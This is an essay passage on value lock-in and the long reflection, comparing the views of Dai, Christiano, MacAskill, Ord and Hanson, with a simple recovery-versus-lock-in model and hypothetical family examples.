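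Dai and Christiano differ mainly about whether people would recover from bad ideas. Dai noticed that Christiano's figures require almost everyone to abandon their bad ideas eventually, and asked what would make them do so. Christiano thought the main cause of the easy failures was that people might become able to have AI hold them to a mistaken view before they had time to abandon it.

We can put these two factors into a simple formula. Suppose everyone starts with a bad idea. Each year a fraction r of those who still hold it freely recover for good, while a fraction k lock it in. If both rates are small and constant, the share of people who end up stuck is

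k / (k + r)

If k is 1% a year and r is 4%, a fifth of them get stuck. If r is only 1%, half do. If r is zero, all of them eventually get stuck, however rare lock-in is.

This also shows when delaying lock-in helps. If nobody can lock anything in for the first thirty years, the stuck share falls from 20% to about 6% when people recover at 4% a year, but only from 50% to 37% when they recover at 1%. People who never recover gain nothing from the delay. So Christiano's optimism about recovery supports his interest in limiting lock-in, while someone as pessimistic as Dai would also want to know how to make people recover faster.

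### How soon could views become permanent?

More recent writers treat lock-in as a danger for this century. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of Formation Research, uses the word for some feature of the world, typically a bad element of human culture, becoming stable for centuries or longer.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so it falls as events settle how good or bad the future will be. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

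Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the mechanisms MacAskill has in mind, including institutions that advanced AI enforces, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to change themselves in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that they will happen, but he thinks they are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes.

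Several of these mechanisms would both make lock-in easier and lower the rate of recovery. If the Marins' grandmother never died, for example, she could outvote or outlast every grandchild who disagreed with her. A family charter enforced by an incorruptible AI could bind the Marins even after none of them believed in it.

*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against assuming that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If the argument is right, people could survive and keep AI aligned but still lose a large part of what they might have had. Dai and Christiano were estimating this kind of loss.

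### When is a change of values progress?

Christiano accepts that values shift from one generation to the next, as long as this happens slowly, through people thinking and talking. He also wants people to use moral philosophy, political philosophy and psychology at every stage to look for clues about the next step, so that they could remove the things they dislike about themselves piece by piece.

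So he judges a change more by how it comes about than by where it leads. This standard avoids locking in today's opinions, but it can be hard to apply. For example, three Marin grandchildren might all want to stop farming. One has discovered that the farm's fertiliser poisons a village well. Another finds farming embarrassing because none of her friends' families do it. The third has come to believe that killing insects is seriously wrong.

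The grandparents would probably accept the grandchild's reason about the well if they knew the facts, so that looks like progress, while the embarrassment looks like drift. But the grandparents might never care about insects, however long they thought about it, and the grandchild might never stop caring. Each side could describe its view as the result of people thinking, talking and raising children, and fashions spread by thinking and talking too. The method Christiano trusts doesn't settle which side has made a mistake.

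The historical record that makes people trust slow deliberation comes from a competitive world. Generations that taught their children absurd things about crops or diseases often suffered for it. If Dai is right that this kind of pressure kept reasoning sound, the same slow process could give worse results once AI protects people from the consequences of false beliefs.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, have proposed giving deliberation far more time than Christiano does. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then takes its time working out what it truly wants, which he calls the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential. He wants people to be confident enough, though not certain,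 about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as genetically improving human biology.

Ord suggests that the deliberation could take centuries or more. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and once mentioned a million years.

Waiting would itself lose little of the future's value. Christiano estimates the loss at a billionth per year of delay, which comes to 0.001% over 10,000 years and 0.1% over a million. People might lose far more, such as 20% or 50%, by deliberating badly. But the waiting would have to be extraordinarily safe, because a one-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster each year adds up to a chance of about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million.

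The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan could itself cause a permanent disaster. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that irreversible change is common. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. For example, people gradually built cities around cars, and that would be very hard to undo now. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government much stronger and more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

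Ord favours only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop a few countries from endangering everyone, partly because a world government could lock in bad values. Those rules might be enough for existential security, but Hanson objects that they wouldn't be enough to keep all other options open.

Hanson adds that over centuries of debate, people would get used to a static world, and many would come to consider it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might go on forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker similarly asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. He also doubts that they could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum.

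One reader of Hanson's essay thought the plan could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle, which would need much less policing. The reply was that reversibility depends on how much people would sacrifice to undo a change, and if they would sacrifice anything, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. Other readers thought that even an endless reflection would be better than letting AI destroy humanity or economic pressure twist people's values. Hanson disagreed about economic pressure. He would rather have an unrestrained economy of human minds copied onto computers, which he described in *The Age of Em*, than a reflection that never ends. So he objects to the plan partly because he minds that alternative less than his critics do.

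*Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people may have to trade off reducing existential risk against keeping their moral options open. A global authority strong enough to prevent every engineered plague could be nearly impossible to dismantle, so creating one would be among humanity's largest irreversible decisions, made before the reflection began.

### Thinking without contact with reality

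*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a long pause in growth and competition would give people more time to think but could make them worse at it. In war and trade, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Even if moral truths are separate from facts about nature, people learn from engineering to follow an argument and take objections seriously, and they can use those habits in philosophy. The essay's historical example is Japan, which made no great advance that the author knows of during its centuries of isolation.

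Ideas would still compete in a static society, but accuracy would help them less. An idea can spread because it is fun to believe, makes the believer look good, supports a claim on other people's resources or shames those who reject it. And if the economy can't grow, people can get richer only at others' expense. They would then put their effort into politics, where moral arguments help people win, and would choose their conclusions before making the arguments.

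The essay acknowledges that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, so this criticism may not apply to what he intended. It also applies only partly to decoupling. Christiano wouldn't stop the economy, so the Marins could get richer without taking anything from their neighbours. But if AI did the engineering, people would lose the practice of testing their ideas against whether a bridge collapses, just as they would if nobody built bridges.

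Safety could also change what people care about. A reader of the essay observed that many people become devoted to a cause because the state of the world makes them desperate. If others have already dealt with every urgent problem, people may form different values, so even a perfectly peaceful setting for deliberation can influence the result. The reader didn't call this good or bad.

MacAskill's later *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* treats the long reflection as one proposal for "viatopia", his term for a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future even if it doesn't yet know what that future looks like. He compares such a society to a teenager who gets a good education without having chosen a career. A less static viatopia might do better than the long reflection.

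### Keeping some discipline

Christiano hopes people can agree on an arrangement that captures some of the discipline of competition without its costs.

Protected deliberation could still let people compete where losing does little harm. For example, states could compete to be great places to live instead of fighting wars. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill similarly suggests allowing fairly free migration during the long reflection, because people's choice to move to a society is at least some evidence that it is better for them.

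*The Great Stagnation* essay supports migration as a check but finds it too weak. A society that lives by extorting money from its neighbours may be very pleasant to live in. A society without children may be slightly happier than one that raises many, and may attract emigrants from it, even though the childless society couldn't exist without them. MacAskill also considers capping each country's population so that none can conquer the rest. Once the most attractive countries reached the cap, people could no longer show that they preferred them by moving there.

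Christiano would prefer to address lock-in by restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. He thinks totalitarian government accounts for only a small part of the risk, although people usually discuss lock-in as a danger of such governments. He isn't sure whether a totalitarian society would be better or worse in this respect than a global democracy. Ordinary citizens could each ask their own AI to hold them to their present beliefs forever.

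The restriction would have to be selective, because people also need commitments to make deals and resist threats. It seems reasonable to allow commitments that mainly limit what people do, such as a promise by the Marins to share a port for fifty years or never to pay extortionists, and to ban those that limit what people can learn. If the Marins told their AI to hide every argument against hospitals, they might never find out that they should withdraw the instruction. Some cases fall between the two. If a charter permanently committed the whole fortune to hospitals, the family could still change its mind but could not redirect the money.

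Christiano also suggests that restrictions could be temporary and relax once people have shown reasonably high competence. This would suit Charlie, who could show that he handles small AI projects safely before being allowed to run a large one. Bob's community could predict prices or epidemics so that others could see whether its reasoning had improved. But these tests measure carefulness and knowledge of facts. Nobody has a comparable test of whether the community's moral conclusions are sane, and Alice could pass the existing tests and still not care what happens to her resources.

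Whoever sets the tests could also keep raising the standard, making a temporary restriction permanent in the way Hanson fears. The restrictions could instead expire on a fixed date unless a large majority voted to renew them. A small group then couldn't keep them in place forever, but the restrictions might expire while Bob's community was still certain about the moon.
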